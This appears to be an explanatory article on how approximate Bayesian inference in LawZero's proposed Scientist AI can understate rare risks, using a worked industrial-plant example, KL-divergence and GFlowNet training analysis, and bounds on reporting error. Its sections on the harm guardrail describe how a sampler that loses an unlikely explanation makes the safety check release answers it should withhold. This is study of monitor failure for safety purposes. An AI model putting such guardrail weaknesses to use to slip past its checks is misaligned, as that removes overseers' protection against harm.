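# How approximate Bayesian inference can distort an AI's honest belief reports

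## What is an honest belief report, and where does approximation enter it?

Bayesian inference is a method for calculating how probable each of several explanations is, given some evidence. Some researchers want to build AI systems around it. Such a system would weigh every possible explanation of the evidence and answer a question with the resulting probability, which the wishes of the person asking would not affect. This probability is a *belief report*. For most questions of interest, no computer can do the calculation exactly. A neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, has to approximate it and may give some explanations the wrong weight or leave them out.

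A prominent design of this kind is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where he is scientific director. One of its first uses would be as a safety check on other AI systems, where underestimating a risk could do real damage.

### Bayes' rule and the weighted average

Take an industrial plant in which one instrument shows an odd reading. There are three possible explanations: a glitch in the sensor, a worn part, or a structural crack. Each has a *prior*, its probability before the reading came in. Each also makes the reading more or less likely, and statisticians call that second number the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the sum of all such products:

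P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′)

Here H is an explanation, D is the evidence, and the sum runs over every explanation H′. The *posterior* is the set of resulting probabilities, one for each explanation given the evidence.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the reading | Product | Posterior | Chance of an accident | Share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor glitch | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.811 | 0.0001 | 0.008% |
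| Worn part | 0.095 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.171 | 0.002 | 0.034% |
| Structural crack | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.901% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.111 | 1 | | 0.94% |

The reading makes the crack 3.6 times as probable as before, though it is still the least likely of the three explanations. The probability of an accident is the chance of an accident under each explanation, multiplied by that explanation's posterior probability and summed over all three. This gives an exact belief report of 0.94%, nearly all of which comes from the crack. Someone who considered only the most probable explanation would have reported 0.01%.

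*Calibration* means that claims prove true as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated system reports 0.94% for ten thousand readings like this one, about 94 accidents follow. Exact Bayesian reports are calibrated whenever the priors and likelihoods match how cases really arise. But a calibrated system can still be useless for telling a dangerous reading from a harmless one. A system that ignored the instrument and always reported 0.28%, the accident rate that follows from the priors alone, would be calibrated over all the plant's readings.

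### Why nobody can compute the average exactly

Three explanations fit in a table, but Scientist AI has to handle sentences, theories or computer programs of any length, because a limit on length might exclude the right explanation. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio suggested making an explanation's prior probability proportional to 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. An explanation ten bits longer than its rival then starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability. Each long explanation is therefore improbable, but there are a great many of them. A hundred bits, roughly a dozen typed characters, can encode more than 10^30 different strings.

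Short explanations also become numerous when they can combine. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the example of wet grass in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains is easy. Estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires summing over every combination of snow, sleet and sun, and over things the question leaves out, such as whether somebody turned on the sprinklers. Forty such yes-or-no conditions give about a trillion combinations.

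The hard part is calculating the total, the 0.111 at the foot of the table. We can compare two explanations without it. The worn part, at 0.019, is nine and a half times as probable as the crack, at 0.002, whatever else might be going on in the plant. But we need the total to turn that ratio into a probability, and the total has to include explanations that nobody has thought of yet. Bengio and colleagues compare this to finding all the mountains in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The traveller can measure the height of the ground where they stand, but can learn of a distant peak only by going there or by guessing from the shape of the land.

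Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of methods, moves between explanations in random steps and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs a new run for every question, and it can get stuck in one group of explanations when only improbable ones lie between that group and the next. In *amortized inference*, developers do most of the computation in advance by training a network once on many questions. The trained network then produces an approximate posterior for a new question much faster.

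Such training does not need a set of correct explanations, which nobody has. The network proposes an explanation, a program computes its score (prior times likelihood), and the training rule adjusts the network until it produces explanations in proportion to their scores. GFlowNets, which build an object step by step, work like this. Bengio and colleagues stress that the training error reaches zero only when the network's distribution equals the posterior, so more computing power can keep improving the approximation without new data. Real networks do not reach zero error. The same group conceded in 2025 that researchers had so far tried these methods only on specialised theories, short enough for a fairly small network to write out.

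### From the first sketch to the Predictor and the Explainer

Bengio first described the design in May 2023, in his blog post *AI Scientists*. It had two networks. The first, called the AI Scientist, would sample theories with probabilities close to the posterior. The second, trained only by the AI Scientist, would answer questions by giving the weighted average of the theories' answers. The system would reject an action if that average put the probability of major harm above a tiny threshold that people set.

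In the 2024 post, Bengio instead proposed searching for any single plausible explanation whose joint probability with the harm exceeded the threshold. For the crack, that joint probability is 0.018 × 0.5, or 0.9%, so a threshold of 0.5% would stop the plant because of the crack alone. Finding one such explanation is enough to reject an action without computing the whole weighted average. That average is the sum of these joint probabilities over all explanations, so at the same threshold the new test rejects only actions that the old one would also have rejected. Bengio worried most about "missing modes", explanations with a high posterior to which the network gives almost no probability, because an approximate system that lacks them can be confidently wrong about harm. A crack at 1.8% hardly counts as a high-posterior explanation, so it is even easier to overlook.

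In 2025 Bengio and colleagues developed the sketch into a research programme. They kept its two parts, a world model that generates causal theories and an "inference machine" that answers questions, and gave more attention to the *guardrail*, which withholds an output, or blocks another AI's action, when the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. They argued for averaging over explanations as a way to avoid overconfidence. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training may settle on either, whereas averaging keeps half the weight on the one that predicts harm.

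By 2026 the question-answering network, now called the Predictor, had become the central part of the Scientist AI proposal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives it a single aim, to model the world accurately and neutrally, and contrasts it with current assistants, which developers train to please. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

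Before training, a step called contextualization marks every record in the data as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, meaning that somebody said something, with the source, venue and date attached. If a maintenance log at the plant contains the line "sensor replaced in March", the training data records that a certain technician wrote this line on a certain day. The Predictor still has to assign a probability to the sensor having been replaced. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains the purpose with an internet full of pages declaring that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would come to repeat the claim. When the sources are marked, each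 new page mainly adds information about the people who write such things.

For a question y in a context x, the Predictor returns a number Q(y | x), its estimate of the exact posterior probability. It can produce this number quickly, in one pass through the network, but Bengio and colleagues regard such direct answers as potentially incoherent, and brittle on unfamiliar questions. A slower method uses a learned sampler, the *Explainer*, to propose a small set of statements that might bear on the question. The system draws true-or-false values for these statements from the Predictor's probabilities, records the Predictor's answer under each draw, and averages the answers.

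In the plant, the Explainer might propose the statement "there is a structural crack". The Predictor would then need to supply three probabilities: 0.018 for the crack given the reading, 0.5 for an accident given the reading and a crack, and about 0.00043 for an accident given the reading and no crack. The weighted average is 0.018 × 0.5 + 0.982 × 0.00043, which is again 0.94%. In the first sketch, from 2023, a theory's weight was how often the sampler drew it. In the 2026 design, the Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies the weights.

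When a query involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must propose a statement about whether that claim is true. For example, if the query includes an inspector's note about a crack, the Explainer must propose a statement about whether the crack exists. If nobody wrote such a note, whether the Explainer proposes that statement depends on what it has learned.

The guardrail has also changed, and now compares releasing an answer with withholding it. The Predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event, specified by the designers, under each option. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. (The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.) Suppose that releasing an answer leads the operators to keep the plant running, with an accident risk of 0.94%, while withholding it leads them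 to stop for an inspection, which cuts the risk to 0.1%. Release then multiplies the odds by about 9.5, which raises the log-odds by 2.25, so the guardrail withholds the answer if its threshold is below 2.25. Because differences in log-odds measure ratios, a tenfold error in the odds has the same effect whether the risk is tiny or large. An error that shrinks both odds by the same factor cancels out. The comparison depends most on explanations under which releasing and withholding the answer lead to different outcomes, such as the crack. The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe option, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

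As of July 2026 LawZero had reported no working prototype. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and it lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. In 2026 Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the plan was to train a scrappy early version soon, and that the mathematical guarantees would probably not apply to it. On July 27 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. So nobody yet knows how large the approximation error of a real Scientist AI would be. The available evidence comes from smaller learned samplers and from language models, which resemble the design only in some respects.

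### Honest does not mean right

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Each answer depends on the prior, the class of models under consideration and the data, not on any preference about the answer's effects. They add that an honest system in this sense can be mistaken. Even the exact posterior goes wrong if the prior is bad, the data are too few or the class of models does not contain the truth, and the network adds its own errors because computing power is limited.

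Suppose cracks are ten times as common in such plants as the prior assumes, 0.05 instead of 0.005. The right report would then be about 8.1%. A system using the old prior would still honestly report 0.94%, understating the danger by a factor of more than eight. Conversely, a manager who says "under 1%" purely to keep the plant open is not being honest, even though the original figures support that statement.

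With approximate inference, a report can meet one part of the definition and fail others. A network that gives the crack too little weight has no motive for doing so, so its report is non-strategic. But if it makes the same error across many plants, its reports are miscalibrated. They also no longer depend only on the prior, models and data, because they are affected by how the network was initialized and when training stopped. It seems fairest to call such a system sincere but wrong, though its sincerity is of limited help to somebody who has to decide whether to shut the plant.

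In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the Predictor's answers come arbitrarily close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions that users ask. From this they derive "epistemic caution", which means that failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. For a chosen level ρ, a failure is a case in which the Predictor gives a probability below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ, or the mirror image near certainty. This definition excludes underestimates of risks smaller than ρ. At ρ = 0.02, no understatement of the plant's 0.94% would count, however extreme. A smaller ρ would catch an extreme understatement. The result covers every ρ, but only in the limit of unlimited training, and it gives no figure for a network with a finite budget. It also concerns only the share of questions on which the Predictor fails, which rare emergencies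 hardly affect.

### Where the errors come in

Some of the error is already in the exact posterior. The prior may be wrong, as with the cracks, or the records may be incomplete or wrongly marked. More computing power does not fix this, since a network that computed the posterior perfectly would reproduce the mistake. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the posterior and leave open whether it reflects the relevant hazards. Their safety theorem concerns coordinated errors and does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

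The small number of draws adds noise. If the system draws "crack" or "no crack" twenty times with the correct probability of 0.018, there is a 70% chance that "crack" never comes up. With 250 draws, the chance falls to about 1%. This kind of error is the easiest to tolerate because it averages out over repeated runs and can be reduced by taking more draws.

Drawing more samples does not correct wrong weights. A Predictor that put the probability of the crack at 0.006 instead of 0.018 would report about 0.34%, and a million draws would give about the same figure. A network's probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. Its direct answer for the accident may differ from the average of its answers with and without the crack, weighted by how likely it thinks each case is. With exact probabilities, the two are always equal.

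The Explainer's choice of statements matters only because the Predictor is approximate. With an exact Predictor, averaging over the crack, the worn part or the colour of the control room would give 0.94% each time, since the probability of an accident given "no worn part" already includes any danger from a crack. The Explainer is meant to bring up considerations that the fast answer handles badly. If it never proposes the crack, the report accounts for the crack only as far as the Predictor already does by itself.

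Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the proposing component need not meet the same safety standard as the Predictor, because a neutral judge can discount a misleading argument. This is convincing for bad proposals but less so for omissions, because the judge cannot consider an argument that was never proposed. Bengio and colleagues would handle approximation error in general with safety margins. If the Predictor's answer is known to lie within some distance δ of the posterior, the guardrail can add δ to every risk estimate and abstain when δ is large. They leave measuring that distance to future work, and an omitted explanation makes it especially hard to measure. As Bengio pointed out in 2024, drawing more samples from a network does not reveal an explanation that the network almost never produces.

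## Why do learned samplers lose unlikely explanations?

Learned samplers lose unlikely explanations mainly because the usual training barely penalizes leaving them out. There are two standard measures of the gap between a sampler and its target. One becomes infinite when an explanation is missing, but developers need a supply of correct explanations to estimate it. They can estimate the other from the sampler's own draws, so they usually train with that one, even though it hardly changes when an unlikely explanation is missing.

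### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Both measures are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. If p(H) is the target's probability for an explanation H, here its posterior, and q(H) is the sampler's probability, then

forward KL = Σ p(H) × ln [p(H) / q(H)]

reverse KL = Σ q(H) × ln [q(H) / p(H)]

Forward and reverse KL divergence, both measured in nats, are zero when the sampler's distribution matches the target and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over draws from the target, so each explanation counts in proportion to its posterior probability. Reverse KL averages over the sampler's own draws, so an explanation the sampler never produces adds nothing to it.

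Suppose a sampler copies its target p exactly, except that it omits explanations with a total posterior probability of m. Its remaining probabilities must still add up to one, so it produces each remaining explanation H with probability q(H) = p(H)/(1 − m). Reverse KL is the average of ln(q(H)/p(H)) over the explanations the sampler produces, which is −ln(1 − m). Forward KL is infinite because it divides by q(H), which is zero for the omitted explanations.

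In the plant example, omitting the crack (m = 0.018) adds 0.018 nats of reverse KL. Omitting the worn part would add 0.19, and omitting the sensor glitch would add 1.67. The penalty depends only on how probable an explanation is, so it is smallest for the crack, even though the crack accounts for nearly all the risk of an accident.

A sampler can also keep the crack as a possible explanation but produce it too rarely. The table assumes that the other two explanations share the crack's lost probability in proportion to their own probabilities.

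| Sampler's probability for the crack | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| 0.000001 | 0.018 | 0.159 |
| 0 | 0.018 | infinite |

Forward KL is infinite when a sampler gives a possible explanation zero probability, but it can be small when that probability is merely tiny. A sampler that produces the crack once in a million draws has practically lost that explanation, yet its forward KL is only 0.16.

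### How a GFlowNet learns

GFlowNets have their own training rule, which doesn't use KL divergence, but they can have the same weakness as reverse KL. *Trajectory balance* (Malkin et al., 2022) proposed a widely used version of the rule.

R(x) is the score of an explanation x, its prior times its likelihood. The network builds x one piece at a time, for example by adding a word to a sentence or an arrow to a diagram. It gives a probability to each possible next piece, and the product of these probabilities is P_F(τ), the probability of the whole path τ. Some explanations have several paths, because the network can add the same arrows in a different order. A second set of probabilities, P_B(τ | x), divides an explanation's score among its paths. The network also learns a number Z, its estimate of the total of all scores. Trajectory balance is the condition that, for every path,

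Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x)

The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

L(τ) = ( ln [ Z × P_F(τ) / (R(x) × P_B(τ | x)) ] )²

A sentence built from left to right can be reached by only one path, so P_B is 1 and the condition becomes Z × q(x) = R(x). In the plant example, the correct Z is 0.111, and the condition holds for the crack because 0.111 × 0.018 = 0.002.

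In each round of training, the network draws a path, and an optimizer adjusts the network and Z to reduce the loss on that path. Whitammer and colleagues proved that a network with zero loss on every path samples explanations exactly in proportion to their scores. But training measures the loss only on the paths drawn. The training draws must be able to include every path, as da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita (2024) also note in *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets*.

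Suppose a network never produces the crack. It gives the glitch a probability of 0.826 and the worn part 0.174, and it has learned Z = 0.109, the sum of the two explanations' scores. Then 0.109 × 0.826 = 0.090 and 0.109 × 0.174 = 0.019, so both explanations meet the condition. The loss is zero on everything the network draws, so a developer who watched only the training loss would think training was finished.

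### Why an explanation that never comes up sends no correction

When the training paths come from the sampler itself, the expected gradient of the trajectory-balance loss is exactly twice that of reverse KL. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) state this result in general form in *GFlowNets and variational inference*. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the network's parameters change, and the optimizer uses it to reduce the loss. For a path τ, the trajectory-balance gradient is twice the log-ratio of the two sides times the gradient of ln P_F(τ). The reverse-KL gradient contains the same product without the factor of two, plus a term that averages to zero because the probabilities of all paths always add up to one.

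The equivalence concerns distributions over paths, but reverse KL over finished explanations is never larger than reverse KL over paths. The equivalence does not hold when the training paths come from a source other than the sampler. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) points out that the loss remains valid on such paths without reweighting. Most of the exploration methods that repair the problem rely on this.

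The strength of the correction is easiest to calculate for a network that has one adjustable number per explanation and converts these numbers into probabilities with the standard softmax function. Forward KL pushes the crack's number up with a force of p − q. Under reverse KL the force is q × [ln(p/q) + reverse KL], so it shrinks along with q. When the sampler gives the crack a probability of 0.006, the forces are 0.012 under forward KL and 0.0066 under reverse KL. At one in a million, they are 0.018 and 0.00001. As the crack's probability approaches zero, the forward KL force therefore rises to its maximum while the reverse KL force nearly disappears.

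Those are averages, and real training uses individual draws. If the crack has a one in a million chance of being drawn, a million training draws have a 37% chance of never producing it. If it is drawn, the loss on that draw is enormous (about 96, with Z at 0.109), but one draw may not be enough to restore the crack's probability. A real network also shares its parameters among explanations, so training on other explanations changes the crack's probability too. This may well help, and the ability to generalize from familiar explanations to unseen ones is a large part of the appeal of GFlowNets. But if the resulting estimate is wrong for an explanation that is never drawn, no training draw corrects it.

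*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen et al., 2026) bounds the sum of forward and reverse KL by a quantity proportional to the square root of the training loss times a coverage ratio. This ratio is the largest value, over all explanations, of an explanation's share of the total disagreement between sampler and target divided by its share of the training draws. When the crack makes up one in a million training draws, it accounts for half of the disagreement, so the ratio is 500,000. Training on draws from the target itself would lower the ratio to about 28. If the crack never appears in training, the ratio is infinite, and a low loss does not guarantee that the sampler is close to the target.

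The effect also appears in experiments where the sampled objects are explanations. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues trained GFlowNets to sample causal graphs, diagrams of which variable influences which, given 100 observations. Five variables allow about 29,000 possible graphs, few enough to list them all and compute the exact posterior. They measured the gap between the samplers and this posterior by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is zero for a perfect match. Networks trained with the trajectory-balance loss on their own draws ended at 0.277, and direct training on reverse KL gave a similar 0.306. Using the same trajectory-balance loss with more exploratory training draws reduced the divergence to 0.0005. With only three variables, networks that learned from their own draws reached 0.022. Each divergence covers all the graphs together, so these figures do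 not show how much of the gap came from unlikely ones.

A learned sampler can lose even a likely possibility that it has the capacity to represent. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, studied a target made of two separate clusters of points, one of which held a third of the probability. The sampler was also a mixture of two clusters, so it could have matched the target perfectly. Under reverse KL, both of its clusters often drifted towards the same target cluster. Once one had settled there, the other lost weight and moved slowly, because the force on a cluster is proportional to its weight.

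When the target clusters were close together, the lost weight eventually came back. The time this takes grows roughly as e^(R²), where R is half the distance between the clusters' centres, in standard deviations. Going from R = 3 to R = 4 makes it about 1,100 times as long, and beyond a critical distance the weight does not come back at all. Soletskyi and colleagues found a similar threshold in normalizing flows, networks that reshape simple random noise into draws from a complicated distribution. For most of their set-ups, the threshold fell as the number of dimensions rose. The formula does not carry over to explanations in words, which are not clusters of points. But a sampler that has learned to describe a sensor glitch may still be far from describing a structural crack, because the two have little in common.

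### Limited capacity and the amortization gap

Some errors would remain even if the training draws covered everything, because an amortized network has to use the same limited set of parameters for every question. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated two parts of this error in image models where one network, the encoder, infers a posterior over the hidden causes of each picture. The approximation gap is the error that remains after fitting the best distribution of the permitted shape to each picture separately. The amortization gap is the extra error from using a single encoder for all pictures. They measured both gaps in nats of reverse KL.

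| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the photographs, a more flexible shape cut the approximation gap to 1.60 but left an amortization gap of 42.12. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. These networks were small by today's standards, and a modern one might do far better. But the smallest gap in the table is more than seventy times the 0.018 nats that losing the crack adds to the error, so a developer who saw only the total error could not notice the loss.

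When a network lacks the capacity to fit a distribution exactly, the choice of KL affects where it makes errors. According to *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021), reverse KL tends to underestimate the tails of a distribution, while forward KL tends to overestimate them. In GFlowNets, limited capacity can also leave errors that don't affect the gradient. Hu and colleagues divide the remaining imbalance into a part that affects the gradient and a part that no small change of the parameters can reduce. The second part is zero for a table with a separate entry for every choice, but a neural network may stop improving while some of it remains.

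### Sharpened scores

Developers sometimes change the target on purpose by raising every score to a power β greater than 1. This corresponds to a lower "temperature" and makes high-scoring objects more dominant. *Trajectory balance* used powers from 4 to 16 in its molecule experiments to find molecules that bind strongly to a protein. This makes sense for drug discovery, but it would badly distort a belief report. Squaring the plant's three scores lowers the probability of the crack from 1.8% to 0.05%, and raising them to the power of 4 lowers it to about one in four million. A sampler that matched this altered target perfectly would have zero loss but would still give the wrong posterior.

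Reinforcement learning, which trains a network to earn a reward, can have the same effect. Developers usually add a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference distribution. Each option's optimal probability is then its reference probability times e^(V/τ), where V is the option's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this formula and notes that every option with a nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability.

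If the reference is the prior, the reward is the log-likelihood and τ is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Halving τ counts the evidence twice. In the plant example, this raises the probability of a crack to 5.9%, because the crack fits the reading best of the three explanations. So sharpening does not always make an unlikely explanation less probable, and it matters whether developers sharpen the whole score or only the likelihood.

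With an ordinary reward, such as a grade for a convincing explanation, the solution has no particular connection to the posterior. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a few outcomes to the goal of maximizing expected reward. The penalty only counteracts this pressure, and replacing the usual reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL one does not remove it. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that if the best strategy's reward exceeds every other strategy's by 100 times the penalty's strength, the other strategies together have at most 1% of the probability.

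### Too few draws

Even a perfect sampler misses the crack in 70% of runs of 20 draws. The chance that n independent draws all miss an explanation with probability p is (1 − p)^n, so 100 draws still miss the crack 16% of the time. It takes 165 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing the crack at least once, and about 3,000 for an explanation with a posterior probability of 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies during training. In one set of *Trajectory balance* experiments, each update used 16 paths. A sampler with the correct probabilities would omit the crack from about 75% of such updates. This does no lasting harm as long as the crack keeps appearing in the others. But if a few unlucky updates lower its probability, the sampler draws it less often and has fewer chances to correct the mistake.

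### What forward KL misses

Forward KL penalizes omissions heavily, but training on it requires draws from the target. Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting and mitigating mode-collapse for flow-based sampling of lattice field theories* that this is circular, because for many purposes somebody who already has representative draws can use them directly and doesn't need a learned sampler. Developers can avoid this problem when they can simulate the whole process, by drawing an explanation from the prior and then a reading from that explanation. In the plant, though, only 0.2% of such simulations would combine a crack with this particular reading.

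Another workaround is to reweight the sampler's own draws, which tends to give a wide but rough fit. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues tested samplers on a 128 by 128 grid with high scores near the four corners. The samplers trained this way, with a forward-KL objective, found all four high-scoring regions sooner than the others did, but spread their probability unevenly within each region, where it should have been flat. On a harder molecule task, forward KL failed. A perfect sampler's log-probabilities would have a correlation of 1 with the log-scores, but no forward-KL setting the group tried averaged more than 0.1.

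Forward KL can also miss regions of the target. The infinite penalty belongs to the exact formula, which averages over the whole target. In practice, the average runs over a finite set of target draws, and a region with no draws contributes nothing. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that generate the configurations of a physical system with the probabilities that physics assigns to them. In two of its tests, plain forward KL missed whole regions of the target. The supposed target draws came from a procedure that started from the network's own output and had never reached those regions. The network recovered all of them once a separate search supplied candidates.

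A hundred perfect draws from the plant's posterior have a 16% chance of containing no crack. If they contain none, a flexible network that fits them closely will learn to give cracks almost no probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes something similar in language models. Fine-tuning on example answers minimizes forward KL, and it can draw probability away from older knowledge that the examples leave out, while reverse KL may preserve that knowledge. The rule of thumb that forward KL covers every possibility holds only for possibilities in the training sample.

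### Lost support, misallocated weight and chance

*Missing mass* is the total probability by which a sampler under-weights parts of its target. It is 0.012 for a sampler that gives the crack a probability of 0.006 instead of 0.018, and 0.018 for one that never produces the crack. These values are similar, but only the first error is easy to repair. The first sampler has *misallocated weight*. It produces the crack a third as often as it should, so counting each crack sample three times corrects the estimate. This factor of three is the crack's *importance weight*, the target's probability divided by the sampler's. The second sampler has *lost support*, and reweighting can't correct its estimate because it produces no crack samples to reweight.

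The boundary between the two is blurred in practice. Most neural samplers give every possible output at least a tiny probability, so they never lose support in the strict sense. Nicoli and colleagues therefore treat a possibility as lost when the sampler's probability is below some small fraction of the target's. If the sampler gives the crack a probability of one in a million, ten thousand draws would include no crack 99% of the time, and any draw with a crack would have an importance weight of 18,000. Whether an explanation counts as lost depends partly on how many draws the developers can run.

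In the Scientist AI design, the Explainer's main risk is lost support, and the Predictor's is misallocated weight. If the Explainer rarely proposes the crack but does propose it for a given question, the low rate doesn't harm that answer. How far the evidence from GFlowNets applies to either network will depend on how LawZero trains that network.

Of these losses, only those from random sampling at answering time are due to chance. With 20 draws from the correct probabilities, most runs contain no crack and report an accident risk of about 0.04%, while a run with one crack reports about 2.5%. Over many runs, these errors average out. Sharpened scores and limited capacity cause systematic errors, because the same network repeats its error every time somebody asks the same question.

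Chance partly determines which explanations a sampler loses during training, through the starting parameters and the early draws. Soletskyi and colleagues found that restarting with a different random seed can avoid the collapse. Once training stops, however, the omission is part of the network and affects every later answer. Averaging the reports of many networks would cancel such errors only if some networks overweighted the crack enough to make up for those that dropped it. Reverse KL makes this unlikely because it penalizes a sampler by only 0.018 nats for never producing the crack, but by 4.0 nats for producing nothing else.

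## How far can one lost explanation move the reported probability?

Losing an explanation changes a reported probability by at most that explanation's posterior probability, but it can shrink a small risk by any factor. If a sampler drops the crack and divides its probability between the other two explanations in proportion to their own probabilities, the plant's reported accident risk falls from 0.94% to 0.043%. The error is only 0.90 percentage points, but the report is too low by a factor of about 22, or 3.1 nats in log-odds. Over ten thousand such readings, the faulty report implies about four accidents instead of 94.

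A guardrail that stopped the plant whenever the estimated risk exceeded 0.1% would stop it given the exact figure but not the faulty one. The reported risk falls below 0.1% once the sampler's probability for the crack is under about 0.11%, so this can happen even if the sampler doesn't miss the crack entirely.

The log-odds guardrail does no better. In the earlier example, withholding the answer led to an inspection that cut the risk to 0.1%. Suppose the inspection reduces only the danger from cracks. A network that has lost the crack explanation then estimates the risk at 0.043% whether or not the guardrail releases the answer. The difference in log-odds falls from 2.25 to zero, so the guardrail releases the answer at any threshold above zero.

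Losing the explanation is harmless for other questions. For example, the probability that the sensor is at fault rises from 81.1% to 82.6%, which would rarely change a decision.

### A bound on the absolute error

Write a(H) for the probability of an accident under explanation H. The exact report is the sum of p(H) × a(H), and the sampler's report is the sum of q(H) × a(H), so the error is

Σ [p(H) − q(H)] × a(H)

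The differences p − q add up to the missing mass m across the explanations that the sampler under-weights. Both sets of probabilities total one, so the sampler's excesses on the other explanations also add up to m. Because each a(H) lies between 0 and 1, the under-weighted explanations contribute between 0 and m to the error, and the over-weighted ones between −m and 0. The total error lies between −m and m.

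This holds for any claim and any number of explanations, provided the system has the right a(H) for each. In the plant, m is 0.018, so the report can be wrong by at most 1.8 percentage points. The actual error is half that because a crack causes an accident only half the time.

No such bound exists for ratios. Suppose a sampler drops explanations with a total posterior of m and rescales the rest. Let a_lost be the average probability of an accident under the dropped explanations and a_kept the average under the others. The sampler reports a_kept, while the exact figure is m × a_lost + (1 − m) × a_kept. Dividing gives

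exact / reported = (1 − m) + m × a_lost / a_kept

With m fixed, this ratio and the gap in log-odds both grow without limit as a_kept shrinks. If sensor glitches and worn parts were a hundred times less dangerous, losing the same crack explanation would understate the risk about 2,090-fold, or by 7.7 nats. The absolute error would still be 0.90 percentage points. If glitches and worn parts were completely harmless, the system would report a risk of zero.

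Dropping explanations can also overstate a risk, but by a factor of at most 1/(1 − m), because the last term of the formula is never negative. For m = 0.018, the overstatement is less than 2%. If a sampler drops only unlikely explanations, its estimates of small risks are therefore either about right or too low.

| Lost explanation | Missing mass | Reported risk | Error in points | Error as a factor | Error in log-odds |
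|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor glitch | 0.811 | 4.94% | +4.00 | 5.2 too high | +1.70 |
| Worn part | 0.171 | 1.10% | +0.15 | 1.2 too high | +0.15 |
| Structural crack | 0.018 | 0.043% | −0.90 | 22 too low | −3.09 |

The worn part is nearly ten times as probable as the crack, but losing it hardly changes the report.

### When an unlikely explanation matters

The same formula shows when a loss is serious. Let r be the lost explanation's contribution to the report (its probability times its effect) divided by the contribution of everything else. Then

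exact / reported = (1 − m) × (1 + r)

When m is small, losing the explanation roughly halves the reported probability if r is 1 and lowers it by about a tenth if r is 0.1. An unlikely explanation therefore matters once its probability times its effect is comparable to the rest of the sum. The crack contributes 0.90% and the other two explanations together contribute 0.042%, so r is about 21.

A crack with a posterior probability of only one in 1,160 would double the plant's risk. If the ordinary explanations were a hundred times less dangerous, a probability of one in 116,000 would be enough to double it. The safer a plant is under its ordinary explanations, the less probable a dangerous explanation can be and still distort the report when it is lost.

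Small losses also add up. Suppose "crack" covers eighteen kinds of crack, each with a posterior of 0.1%. Losing one kind lowers the report by 0.05 percentage points, about a twentieth of its value. But a sampler that drops every explanation below 0.2% loses all eighteen, and the report falls to 0.043% again.

### Epistemic caution at different levels

Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution through failures at a chosen level ρ. If P(y | x) is the exact posterior probability, a query is a failure when either

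Q(y | x) < ρ/2 and P(y | x) > ρ, or

Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 and P(y | x) < 1 − ρ.

A Predictor is ρ-epistemically cautious, for a given distribution of queries, if the probability of drawing a failure tends to zero as training compute grows. It is epistemically cautious if this holds for every ρ between 0 and 1. The (ρ, ε) version, for a network with a fixed amount of training, requires the probability of a failure to be at most ε.

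The table applies the definition to the plant, where the exact risk is 0.94%.

| ρ | Crack lost (report 0.043%) | Crack at 0.006 instead of 0.018 (report 0.34%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | no failure | no failure |
| 0.8% | failure | failure |
| 0.5% | failure | no failure |
| 0.1% | failure | no failure |
| 0.05% | no failure | no failure |

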